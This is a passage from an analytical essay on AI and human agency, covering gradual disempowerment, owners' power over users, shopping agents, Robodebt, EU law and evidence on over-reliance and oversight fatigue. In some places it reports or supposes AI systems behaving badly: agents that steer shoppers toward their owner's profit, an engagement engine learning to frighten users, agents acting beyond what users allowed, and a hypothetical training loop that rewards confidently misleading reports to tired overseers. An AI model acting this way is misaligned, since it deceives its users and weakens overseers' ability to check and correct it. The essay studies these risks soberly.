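One objection is that people can take decisions back. If they hand decisions over in small steps, they should be able to reverse each one. Someone who dislikes an AI agent's results can cancel it, and a hospital can have its doctors read scans again. Organizations do sometimes abandon software that serves them badly.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition discourages putting people back in charge. A shipping firm that did this for its routes might lose customers to a firm that didn't. A country that kept people in charge of its defences might fear one that reacted faster. Even if everyone preferred more human control, they might hesitate to go first.

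That reply is stronger for some decisions than for others. A court that keeps human judges will not lose its cases to a rival court. Where firms do compete, a law can bind them all, as limits on working hours do, so that no firm loses business to a domestic rival by obeying. Laws help much less between countries, because no government above them can enforce the limits. The argument about competition is therefore most worrying for armies and for industries that trade across borders, and it gives a school board no reason to hand its decisions to machines.

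A second reply is that people may lose the skills they would need. RAND's interview gives three reasons why the end state might be irreversible: AIs in control would have to choose to hand power back, people might no longer have the expertise to use it, and AI would be part of so many decision-making structures that removing it would be complicated and expensive. Only the first reason assumes that machines already have the final say, so the other two could make delegation hard to reverse much earlier.

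Skills can also disappear from a whole community. MIT summarizes a model in which AI agents give people good information, which reduces their reasons to learn things for themselves. Individual learning adds to general knowledge, so when people learn less, general knowledge shrinks. In this model, modestly accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off. There can also be a tipping point if general knowledge drops below a critical level.

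This would be a problem for those who want the most accurate machine to decide, since its accuracy discourages people from learning. But the result follows from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of lost skills among people who use AI. A community could also pay people to keep learning, much as it pays firefighters to train on days without fires.

### Owners and laws

Another objection is that machines cannot hold legal power. An AI system cannot own a house or sit in parliament, and the company that runs it can switch it off. If AI makes the economy richer, the profits belong to shareholders, and governments can tax them. The forest near Berlin that was meant to own itself ended up with a human board, which shows how firmly the law still ties property to people.

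Kulveit and colleagues agree that people might keep receiving income from capital, and in their milder scenario many people live well. But they think ownership could become a formality. Shareholders may own a company whose markets move too fast for them to follow, and elect directors who approve whatever the software recommends. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that some AI systems might effectively own themselves.

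Shareholders already leave most decisions to managers they barely know, but their ownership still has value because they can sell their shares or replace the board when profits fall. So the law probably gives people more control over machines than the argument for gradual disempowerment implies, at least while human judges enforce it. But only owners have this control, so a worker with no shares, whose labour nobody needs, gets little protection from someone else's ownership of the machine that replaced her.

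### What could happen and how likely it is

A final objection is that neither work shows that people will lose their influence. Moon and Boudreaux's model identifies an end state and offers ways to measure the distance from it, which is different from showing that the world is heading there. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on several claims in a row: that institutions serve people largely because they need them, that AI will remove most of the need, that voting and law will not make up for it, and that losses in one area will spread to the others. Someone who found each of these 70% likely, given the ones before, would put the chance of all four at about 24%. (The figures are only an illustration.)

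The first claim is also hard to test, because no large society has ever done without its people's labour. Oil states come closest, but they differ from one another. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the institutions they discuss already serve people imperfectly. If governments often ignored most of their citizens even while needing them, that need protected people less than the argument implies, and people would lose less if it disappeared.

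Still, even a much lower chance than one in four of a permanent loss would be a good reason to act. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They recommend first measuring things such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the share of widely consumed culture created mainly by people, and the complexity of new laws, which indicates whether citizens can still understand them.

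### Thresholds and tests

Moon and Boudreaux propose that governments consider minimum requirements for human participation where the stakes are high, such as in democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. The right minimum would depend on what makes a decision legitimate in each field and how easily people could reverse it. They suggest that a body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the mix of people and AI in decision-making groups as one dimension of AI risk, alongside reliability and security.

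In the committee example, a rule that at least three of the five members must be people would stop the AIs from forming a majority by themselves. But two AIs could still decide the outcome whenever the people disagreed, and the 17 school sites would still be missing. A useful threshold would have to cover the agenda as well as the vote. For instance, it could require that members see every option and that any two of them can put one back on the list.

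Moon and Boudreaux also want developers' evaluations to go beyond a model's abilities and safety, using tests designed by researchers to show when an AI system reduces the number of people in a group that makes decisions, influences the outcome or filters the options. RAND is developing what Boudreaux calls agency audits, which governments, companies and researchers could use when a new model comes out. The results would depend heavily on how an organization used the model, since a chatbot that only drafts minutes for one committee can choose which options another committee considers.

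Finally, they propose that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. That ability depends on keeping enough people who have the expertise, know how the institution works, and have ways to deliberate together. A benefits office could test itself by switching off its software for a week and having staff decide new claims from the files. If they could not, the office would know that it could make little use of its right to override the software, and it could start retraining staff while some of them still remembered how to do the work. The test would slow decisions for a week, including for families waiting for their payments.

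## The case that power passes to those who run the machines

Some critics think that machines have no power of their own, and that whoever sets a machine's goals, defaults and limits makes the decisions that others attribute to AI. When a benefits office tells a family that "the computer" has stopped their payments, for example, it leaves out the officials who chose the rule, bought the software and decided how closely to check it. These critics think talk of machines taking over makes the same omission.

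Whoever chooses a machine's settings can decide a great deal. The company behind a navigation app, for example, chooses whether the "best" route is the fastest or the cheapest. On this view, some people gain the power that others lose, unlike in gradual disempowerment.

### Which humans are in control

In the summer of 2022, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology experts whether AI systems in 2035 would let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions that matter in their lives. Of the 540 respondents, 56% said no and 44% said yes, according to Pew's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023).

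The survey's organizers invited more than 10,000 people and encouraged them to pass the link on. Pew Research Center warns that the results describe only those who chose to answer, so they don't represent experts in general. The split shows that many informed people disagreed, but the respondents' essays are more useful than the percentages.

danah boyd, who writes her name in lower case and founded the research institute Data & Society, objected to the question. In an essay published by Pew Research Center, she complained that its yes-or-no format limited her own agency, and argued that asking which decisions machines will make misses the point. She would ask "Who has power over whom?" and who can shape technology to keep it that way. Many workplace tools, for example, assume that managers should have power over workers. boyd doesn't think this leaves everyone else helpless. Technology makes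 some futures easier to reach and others harder, and people can still resist, though it may cost them more.

Paul Saffo, a Silicon Valley forecaster, wrote in the same collection that AI systems will never be truly autonomous because they "will always work for someone", and that this someone will not be the user. He thinks Uber's software calculates how high fares can go before the customer walks away and how much the company can take from the driver's share, though in theory it could work to improve rides and drivers' incomes. He predicts that the people who manage AI will leave users just enough agency to keep them from noticing their captivity. That prediction is hard to test because a user who feels free could be evidence for or against it.

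J. Nathan Matias, who leads the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, made a version of this argument that is easier to check. He expected people in 2035 to ask which humans are in control, whether those humans understand the systems they operate, and whether anyone will hold them accountable for failures.

Elon repeated the exercise between December 2025 and February 2026, with different questions. Anderson and Rainie (2026), in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, describe the replies of 386 experts, again from a non-random sample. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* gives the full results. Most respondents (82%) expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years. Asked about life once AI has that larger role, 19% thought it would influence, guide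 or control nearly all human activity and decisions, and another 37% thought it would do so for most. The combined 56% matches the pessimistic share in the earlier round only by coincidence. The new question also counts influence together with control, so the results don't show how many respondents expected AI to control decisions.

Anderson and Rainie report that the experts worried most about loss of agency. It ranked lower in the Delphi study, but participants there compared it with dangers such as cyberattacks. Elon University instead invited essays on how people would cope as AI shaped their decisions and daily lives.

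Several of the 2026 essays discuss who runs AI systems. Russ White, a network engineer quoted in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Essays–Chapter 6*, expects the people who own, develop and manage these systems to control society. Fernando Barrio, a law professor in Britain, thinks AI moves uncertainty out of open disagreement between people and into opaque technical systems, where those in power act indirectly and nobody is clearly responsible.

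### Power over other people

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, distinguishes two kinds of power in *Automatic Authorities* (2024). "Power to" is the ability to get things done, and "power over" is the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise wouldn't. A chatbot that helps a tenant write a letter increases her power to do things, but it may also give the company that runs it power over her.

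One person can exercise power over another by affecting how well her life goes, changing her options, or influencing what she believes and wants. Organizations use AI in all these ways. A bank's software helps decide who gets a loan. An image generator blocks requests to draw a celebrity's face, which removes an option instead of punishing anyone for choosing it. A social network suggests whom to follow, which gives its users options they might not have had.

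Lazar measures such power by its degree (how strongly it affects someone), its scope (how much of her life it covers) and its concentration (how many people are subject to the same power-holder). An effect too weak to matter to one person can matter a great deal when it reaches millions. If two parties had 500,000 supporters each, the owner of a news app could turn a tied election into a victory by 5,000 votes by persuading one in every 200 of one party's supporters to switch to the other, even though the app had almost no power over any single reader.

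In *Lecture I*, Lazar (2024) calls the systems that connect people, such as search engines, online shops and chatbots, algorithmic intermediaries. These systems can monitor the people they connect and change how those people interact in real time, which a telephone line cannot do. Lazar argues that a person's relationship with a bot is, so far, really a relationship with the people who design it, deploy it or direct the company behind it. Boyd and Saffo's position depends on this claim, although Lazar thinks generative AI may eventually make it untrue.

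Lazar thinks people can use this power properly if they pursue justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and have the authority to do so. A social network that removes death threats pursues a good end. But even with a more accurate filter, its procedure may be bad if users cannot appeal against mistakes, and it may lack authority if nobody with the right to do so gave it the job of making rules for public debate.

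### The kind master

Even a company that treats its users well may hold too much power over them. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit explained why in his 1997 book *Republicanism*, which revived an old idea of freedom as the absence of domination. People are dominated when someone has the power to interfere in their choices at will and they cannot effectively contest that power. Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never interfere, but the slave is still unfree because he depends on the master's goodwill and has to keep it.

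By the same reasoning, a law can interfere with people without dominating them. A citizen who pays a tax she dislikes can challenge the assessment in court and vote against the government that imposed it.

A woman might sell handmade lamps through an online marketplace that has always ranked her near the top. The company has never harmed her, but it could move her to page nine tomorrow without giving a reason, and if she knows this she may think twice before criticizing it in public. In the 2026 Elon canvassing, 31% of respondents expected most people to be more satisfied than dissatisfied with AI's influence over their lives, and 32% expected the opposite. On Pettit's account, these answers would not settle whether people are free, because the lamp seller is perfectly satisfied even though the company has this power over her.

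One could object that this makes domination too common, since everyone depends on powers they can't contest, such as an employer's opinion of their work. Pettit would reply that domination comes in degrees, and that the chance to leave reduces it. If there were five marketplaces with similar numbers of buyers, the lamp seller would have little to fear from any of them. But someone who claims unemployment benefit can't apply to another government, so her protection has to come from a right to contest the decision.

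### Whom a shopping agent serves

AI shopping agents may bring this problem into ordinary purchases. A shopper who asks an agent for running shoes assumes it works for her, but the company that runs it may also sell shoes or take a commission from retailers that do.

Bartholomew and Becher, two law professors who study automated shopping, wrote in April 2026 that companies design shopping agents to influence people as well as to assist them. They cite research in which such systems shaped preferences, increased spending and made shoppers less likely to return purchases. Salesforce, a business software company, advertises agents that can "effortlessly upsell", meaning persuade a customer to buy something more expensive. Mastercard reports that its assistant, Shopping Muse, leads to a purchase 15% to 20% more often than an ordinary search does.

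These figures do not prove manipulation. Mastercard has a product to promote, and shoppers may buy more often because the assistant finds what they were looking for. Fewer returns could mean better choices. To tell help from pressure, researchers would have to ask shoppers weeks later whether they were glad they bought the item, and compare their answers with those of people who had searched without the assistant.

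Steering may also give the shopper no reason to complain. Suppose two kettles suit her equally well, but the platform earns $2 on one and $8 on the other. If its agent always picks the second, she gets a good kettle at a fair price, but the first kettle's maker goes out of business and she never learns why. *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* (Bartholomew and Becher, The Regulatory Review, 2026) warns that dominant retailers could use agents to favour their own goods, and that a biased algorithm may be much harder to detect than a biased salesperson.

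Bartholomew and Becher cite a survey by the consultancy Bain & Company in which most consumers did not want an agent to complete a purchase by itself. In an experiment on booking travel, participants who learned that their choices were predictable deliberately picked trips that did not match their stated preferences, to show that nobody else was choosing for them.

### Legal duties for shopping agents

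Bartholomew and Becher point out that consumer law assumes a person is deliberating at some point in the transaction. Rules against false advertising protect people from misleading claims, and nutrition labels give them information, but neither does much for a shopper who never sees the advertisement or the packet. According to Public Citizen's *Bartholomew & Becher paper on AI shopping agents*, their article *The End of Shopping* describes agents that can open accounts, cancel subscriptions and complete purchases without human oversight.

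They propose four legal measures:

- Standard labels would show which sources an agent consults, how it weighs its recommendations and whether it favours affiliated sellers. Independent auditors would verify them.
- Consumers could move their preferences, purchase history and agent profile to a competing service.
- Every agent would have an off button, for purchases such as gifts or for taking part in a boycott.
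- Any law on shopping agents would expire after a set period unless legislators renewed it, because the technology changes quickly.

The right to move is probably the most valuable of these, since a company has more reason to treat customers well when they can easily leave. Labels are a weaker protection. People use agents partly to avoid reading product information, so few will read the agent's own label, though journalists and competitors might. An agent could also disclose that it favours its owner's goods and go on favouring them.

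A stronger rule would require loyalty. Lawyers and trustees have a fiduciary duty to put the interests of the people they serve before their own. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes a growing debate about applying such duties to shopping agents. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who took part in the 2022 canvassing, told Pew Research Center that people would need confidence that a system decides with their best interests in mind. He called this "loyal AI" and thought it a high bar for the technology of the time.

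American law already offers some protection. A provider that makes sellers pay for a listing, or gives preference to its own goods, may be breaking competition and consumer law. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts, a person can also cancel a purchase made by an agent if she had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, even her own. But this rule wouldn't help the woman with the kettle, because nobody made an error.

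### Robodebt

A government can do more harm than a shop because people cannot switch to another one. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used automation to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits. It used no AI in the modern sense, but Lazar argues that this matters little because simple programs often raise the same moral and political problems as complex ones.

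People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office held figures for the whole year. The scheme compared the two. If they seemed not to match and the person supplied no other evidence, the software divided the annual income evenly across the year and treated the result as the person's actual income for each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,300 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and nothing for the other 13. Her income for the year is A$16,900, and dividing it by 26 gives an average of A$650 a fortnight.

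| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned each fortnight | A$1,300 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | A$650 | A$650 |

She claimed benefits only while she was out of work and truthfully reported that she had earned nothing. The average makes it look as if she concealed A$650 every fortnight. Under a simplified benefit (not the real Australian rules) that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, an income of A$650 would reduce her payment by A$250. Over 13 fortnights, the software would calculate a debt of A$3,250, although she owes nothing.

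Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year but goes wrong for people with casual or seasonal work, who are also more likely to need benefits for part of the year. Under the scheme, they then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Previously, officials had often obtained such records directly from employers.

Ministers and officials made these choices, not the software, and they had been warned. In 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way would not be lawful without a change in legislation. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in favour of some people who contested their debts, finding that an average alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal these rulings, but it kept sending the letters. Few other people heard about the rulings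 because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had calculated by averaging was unlawful. In approving a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

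The Royal Commission into Robodebt, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, published its report in July 2023. It described the scheme as "neither fair nor legal", and heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt claims. By its figures, the scheme saved about A$406 million but cost about A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The commission made 57 recommendations, including that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, that departments explain in plain language how their systems work, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules.

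Robodebt is good evidence that blaming a machine can hide human decisions. It also shows that individual appeals may not be enough, since the government could lose one case and go on using the same formula against everyone else. In the 2026 collection, Marc Rotenberg, who directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argues that individuals cannot be expected to find the errors in complex systems on their own, and that effective challenges need courts, regulators and ombudsmen.

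### Rights to a human and an explanation

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organization that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

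A company might try to get around the word "solely" by having one firm calculate a score and another make the formal decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed much of this loophole in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving her score from the credit agency SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender decided. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant could have nobody to challenge, since the agency would deny having made a decision and the lender might be unable to explain the score. The court thus recognized that a firm can determine an outcome without formal authority to decide it.

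In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in a concise and intelligible form, which of her personal data the system had used and how. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides.

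This standard would have made Robodebt much easier to challenge, had it applied in Australia. Anyone who read "we divided your annual income by 26" could have seen the mistake. A system that learns its rules from millions of past cases is harder to explain so simply. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that the two common remedies, publishing how a system works and telling people what would have changed their result, create new kinds of dependence among experts, officials and the public. Lazar sets a demanding test for those who use such systems, arguing in his notes for a talk that, with rare exceptions, the powerful can exercise power legitimately only if they can adequately explain their decisions.

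Article 22 may become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it so that a company could rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision.

By contrast, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or entitlement to public benefits, so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for most listed uses and August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect on 27 July postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

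Even if the duties apply and overseers do check decisions, Article 14 will not by itself reduce the power of those who run the machines. The overseer normally works for the bank or the benefits office. She may correct its mistakes, but she answers to it, so her oversight gives the applicant no power over it. To gain that power, the applicant needs a right to contest the decision before somebody independent.

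### When the owners lose control

The view that power passes to the owners of the machines assumes that the owners control them. Some participants in the 2022 canvassing doubted this. David Barnhizer, a retired law professor, wrote that companies and governments are running an experiment over which they have virtually no control. James Morris, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, described how Facebook set its AI engine to increase users' engagement, and the engine learned on its own that surprising or frightening information kept them on the site. In the 2026 round, Nisan Stiennon, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, warned that the methods used to align AI with the people it works for are not completely effective.

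In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar suggests that a system very likely has power over someone if it can substantially affect her, could have acted otherwise and is not under another agent's effective control. It doesn't have to be conscious or morally responsible. He thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users. This view is hard to reconcile with his claim in *Lecture I* that relationships with bots are still ultimately relationships with people.

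Who holds power depends largely on what counts as effective control. A company that cannot predict what its chatbot will tell a user may still be able to withdraw it, and so controls whether the chatbot answers at all, even without controlling each answer. Both the chatbot and the company can then have power over the user, but the company's power is more important because the company can end the chatbot's.

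Lack of control doesn't excuse the owners either. If engineers find that their software keeps people online by frightening them, and the managers leave it running because it is profitable, the managers have made a decision. Owners have a better excuse when they could not have known what the software was doing, or when they try to stop a system and fail. If they often failed to stop their systems, the answer to boyd's question about who has power over whom would have to include machines.

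### Agents on the other side

Software can also strengthen people against institutions. Bartholomew and Becher accept that a shopping agent can compare prices across sellers, track discounts, sift thousands of reviews and read the terms of service, which few people do. It can do this without the lapses of attention that companies exploit with confusing menus and fake reviews. Large companies have long employed people to do such work, and a good agent would give some of the same help to a shopper with little time.

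Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology policy think tank in Washington, argued in Pew Research Center's 2022 canvassing that there is little to worry about, because a company can't sell a system that doesn't improve people's lives. That may be true when the people affected are also the customers, but not when a government buys a program to use on benefit claimants, who have no say in the purchase. Even a shopper may keep using a biased agent if its choices are good enough and she can't see the alternatives.

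Agents could do more for citizens than for shoppers. The woman with the averaged debt might have given her letter and bank statements to an agent, which could have compared her income fortnight by fortnight and drafted an appeal. It might also have made mistakes, as chatbots do with legal deadlines. As the tribunal cases showed, winning her own appeal would not have stopped the letters to other people. An agent run by a welfare charity for thousands of claimants could have found the same error in letter after letter and given a court the evidence to stop the scheme earlier.

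Institutions can refuse to deal with such agents. In March 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI agents are starting to act inside the transaction*, an American federal court issued a preliminary injunction for Amazon against Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop for its users. The court found that the agent may have broken federal hacking law even though its users had authorized it, because a user's permission does not override a merchant's express ban. The injunction is not a final judgment, and shops have good reasons to keep out some bots, such as those that buy up concert tickets. But if other courts agree, a retailer could ban every agent except its own, and shoppers who wanted to use an agent that worked only for them would have to shop elsewhere.

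## Whether people trust deciding machines to the right degree

Even a shopping agent that worked only for its user would make mistakes, and the user would have to decide which of its choices to check. Advocates of partnership need people to rely on a machine more when it is reliable and less when it isn't. Those who fear gradual disempowerment expect people to approve whatever the machine proposes, which would leave people only nominally in charge. Advocates of machine decision worry that people will reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Experiments have found that people make both mistakes, accepting bad advice from machines and rejecting good advice.

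### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*. Reliance means acting as if a thing will work, and trust adds the expectation that the other party takes our interests into account, so only someone we trust can betray us. Baier gave the example of Kant's neighbours, who could use his regular habits as a clock. If he slept in one day, they might be disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were counting on his routine, not his goodwill.

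A driver who follows a navigation app relies on it, and she is annoyed if it sends her down a closed road. If she learns that the company sent her past a restaurant that had paid for the traffic, she may feel betrayed by the company rather than the app. Most experiments on "trust in AI" measure reliance, or people's estimates of how often a machine is right, and provide little evidence about whether people expect goodwill from it.

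Trust in a machine is calibrated when it matches the machine's reliability on each kind of question, not just on average. For example, a travel assistant might be right about train times 95% of the time and about visa rules 65% of the time. A traveller who thinks it is right 80% of the time about both will check too many train times and too few visa rules.

How much to check an answer also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If checking a visa rule takes ten minutes and a mistake would waste five hours at an airport, the check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above one in thirty, assuming the check always catches it. A person can therefore sensibly accept a doubtful restaurant recommendation and still double-check a much more reliable answer about the dose of a medicine.

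### Aversion and appreciation

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named one way people misjudge how much to trust a machine "algorithm aversion". In most of their experiments, people and a statistical model each used application data to forecast how well business students would do. Some participants first saw how the model had performed. All participants then chose whether to tie their bonus to the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model's performance were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They had also seen it make mistakes, and they seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily.

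In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to advice when told that it came from an algorithm than when told that it came from other people. The researchers called this "algorithm appreciation". Their participants made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph or a song's future place in the charts, and could revise them after receiving advice. Professionals who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and their estimates were less accurate as a result.

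These findings are compatible because Dietvorst's participants turned against an algorithm after seeing it err, whereas Logg's had seen no errors. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, note that people also rely less on algorithms for tasks they regard as subjective. Dietvorst's and Logg's experiments both predate today's chatbots, which explain themselves fluently and handle many kinds of task in one conversation.

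That versatility creates a problem, because people can carry their opinion of an AI from one task to another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with its accuracy fixed separately for each task. Participants revised their opinion of the AI in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, implies. At that rate, someone whose evidence justified cutting an estimate from 90% to 70% would cut it only to about 80%. People who rated the AI ten points higher at the end of one task also began the next by rating it three or four points higher. Some carry-over may be reasonable, since skill at one task is weak evidence of skill at another, but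 it means that people can rely too much on a chatbot's travel plans because it was good at grammar.

The best-known form of excessive reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, such as a pilot shutting down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning, and errors of omission, such as a pilot overlooking a real fire because no warning sounded.

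### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) think that generative AI brings a more general kind of dependence. They call it "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. It resembles what Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno call AI delegation, except that the decision doesn't have to be consequential.

Participants answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the most famous question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

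In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot, which they did on slightly more than half of the questions. Those who consulted it followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their own answers (77% on average, against 65% for those working alone), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

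In the third experiment, which had 450 participants, some learned immediately whether each answer was right and earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct one. The table shows the percentage of questions that people answered correctly.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
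| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

With rewards and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot rejected its wrong advice 42.3% of the time, up from 20.0% without them. But they still did much worse when its advice was wrong than participants did with no chatbot.

In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per question. When they consulted the chatbot, they followed 72.3% of its wrong advice and 67.4% of its right advice. The gap may be chance, but there is no sign that people in a hurry could tell good advice from bad. This is discouraging for hospitals and benefits offices, where the person who must approve a machine's output is often in a hurry.

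The 79.8% figure overstates the harm because the chatbot's wrong answers were ones people find tempting anyway. Participants without it got more than half of the questions wrong, so someone who "surrendered" to the 10-cent answer might have written it down unaided. A better measure is the drop in accuracy of about 14 points, from 45.8% to 31.5%.

If the chatbot is right on a share *r* of the questions, the first experiment's results imply an average score of 71.0*r* + 31.5(1 − *r*), which equals the unaided score of 45.8 when *r* is about 0.36. Even a chatbot that was right four times in ten would therefore have raised people's scores, provided they treated its advice the same way. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy. This supports advocates of machine decision more than advocates of partnership, who need people to notice when the machine is wrong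 in a particular case.

The chatbot's mistakes were also hard to notice. Without feedback, participants could find one only by solving the puzzle themselves, and they had little reason to do that when not much depended on the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance even when they had an incentive to be accurate, though the stakes affected whether the advice replaced their judgment or merely informed it. In those experiments the AI was almost always wrong, so they don't show what happens with one that is usually right.

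### What people want to hand over

When people imagine handing over a task, they are choosier than these experiments suggest. Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI between April and July 2026. Each person rated one scenario from each of nine areas of life, including travel, personal finance and mental health. On a five-point scale, average trust in a team of a human and an AI agent was 3.43, about the same as for a human worker alone (3.41) and considerably higher than for an AI agent alone (3.02).

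Trust in the agent ranged from 2.49 for mental health and emotional support to 3.33 for learning. People wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. Some people, describing the help they wanted, said the AI should stop just before the final step. One wanted an agent to find a time for an appointment but to ask before confirming it.

Wheeler and colleagues call this preference bounded autonomy, but only 8.8% of the written answers they could classify explicitly asked for review, approval or the final say. Many other people may have assumed they would have the final say, since two-thirds of the answers asked for help or collaboration. The survey also can't show whether anyone's trust was calibrated, because the agents were imaginary and had no track record to compare it with.

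A small study with a real agent suggests the same. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, the program behind the gym booking, for five everyday tasks. They trusted the agent least (3.10 out of 5) when it sent an email to a professor, and this was also the action they most wanted to approve first (4.65). They worried less about having it check an assignment before submission, which had higher stakes but a result they could verify. Their concern seemed to depend on whether an action was irreversible and visible to other people.

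Some students regretted letting the agent act without a preview even though they rated the result a success. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". It is closer to a failure of trust in Baier's sense than to a failure of reliance, since the agent worked but went beyond what its user would have allowed.

These students had sensible views about when an agent should ask for approval. But people who want an agent to ask may still not pay attention to its requests, especially after dozens in one day.

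### Oversight that weakens the overseer

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in 1983 as an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and loses touch with what is going on, but still has to step in when the machine fails. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the way companies now design and deploy AI agents makes this worse. Two of the three work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

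Their argument starts with the overseer's workload. Someone using an agent has to pursue her own goal while granting permissions, judging whether each step is safe and foreseeing side effects. The agent produces plans, actions and reasoning faster than she can read them. After many permission requests, she develops "approval fatigue" and stops looking closely at what she approves.

She then starts taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Meanwhile, her skills decline for lack of practice, and people who learn a job with an agent from the start may never acquire those skills.

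Training could then reinforce the problem. If a company trains its agent on customers' approvals, every careless approval counts as a success. Suppose one version of an agent lists six risks before deleting a folder and another says confidently that the folder is safe to delete. Tired users will approve the second more often, so training will favour it, even if the company means to reward good work.

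Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility and do not claim to have observed it. The evidence for the earlier steps is uneven. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of programmers who use agents, notes that research on oversight has mostly dealt with conventional AI. Some of the evidence that skills decline comes from users' own reports and from a study that found less brain connectivity in people writing essays with a chatbot. Lower brain activity is unsurprising when a machine is helping, and it does not show that the writers had lost any ability. Stronger evidence has to come from people who work without the machine after getting used to it.

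### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Doctors performing a colonoscopy look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are better protected against cancer. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, software that marks suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

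Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors perform without AI after they have started using it. Four Polish centres introduced AI software in late 2021, and it then switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

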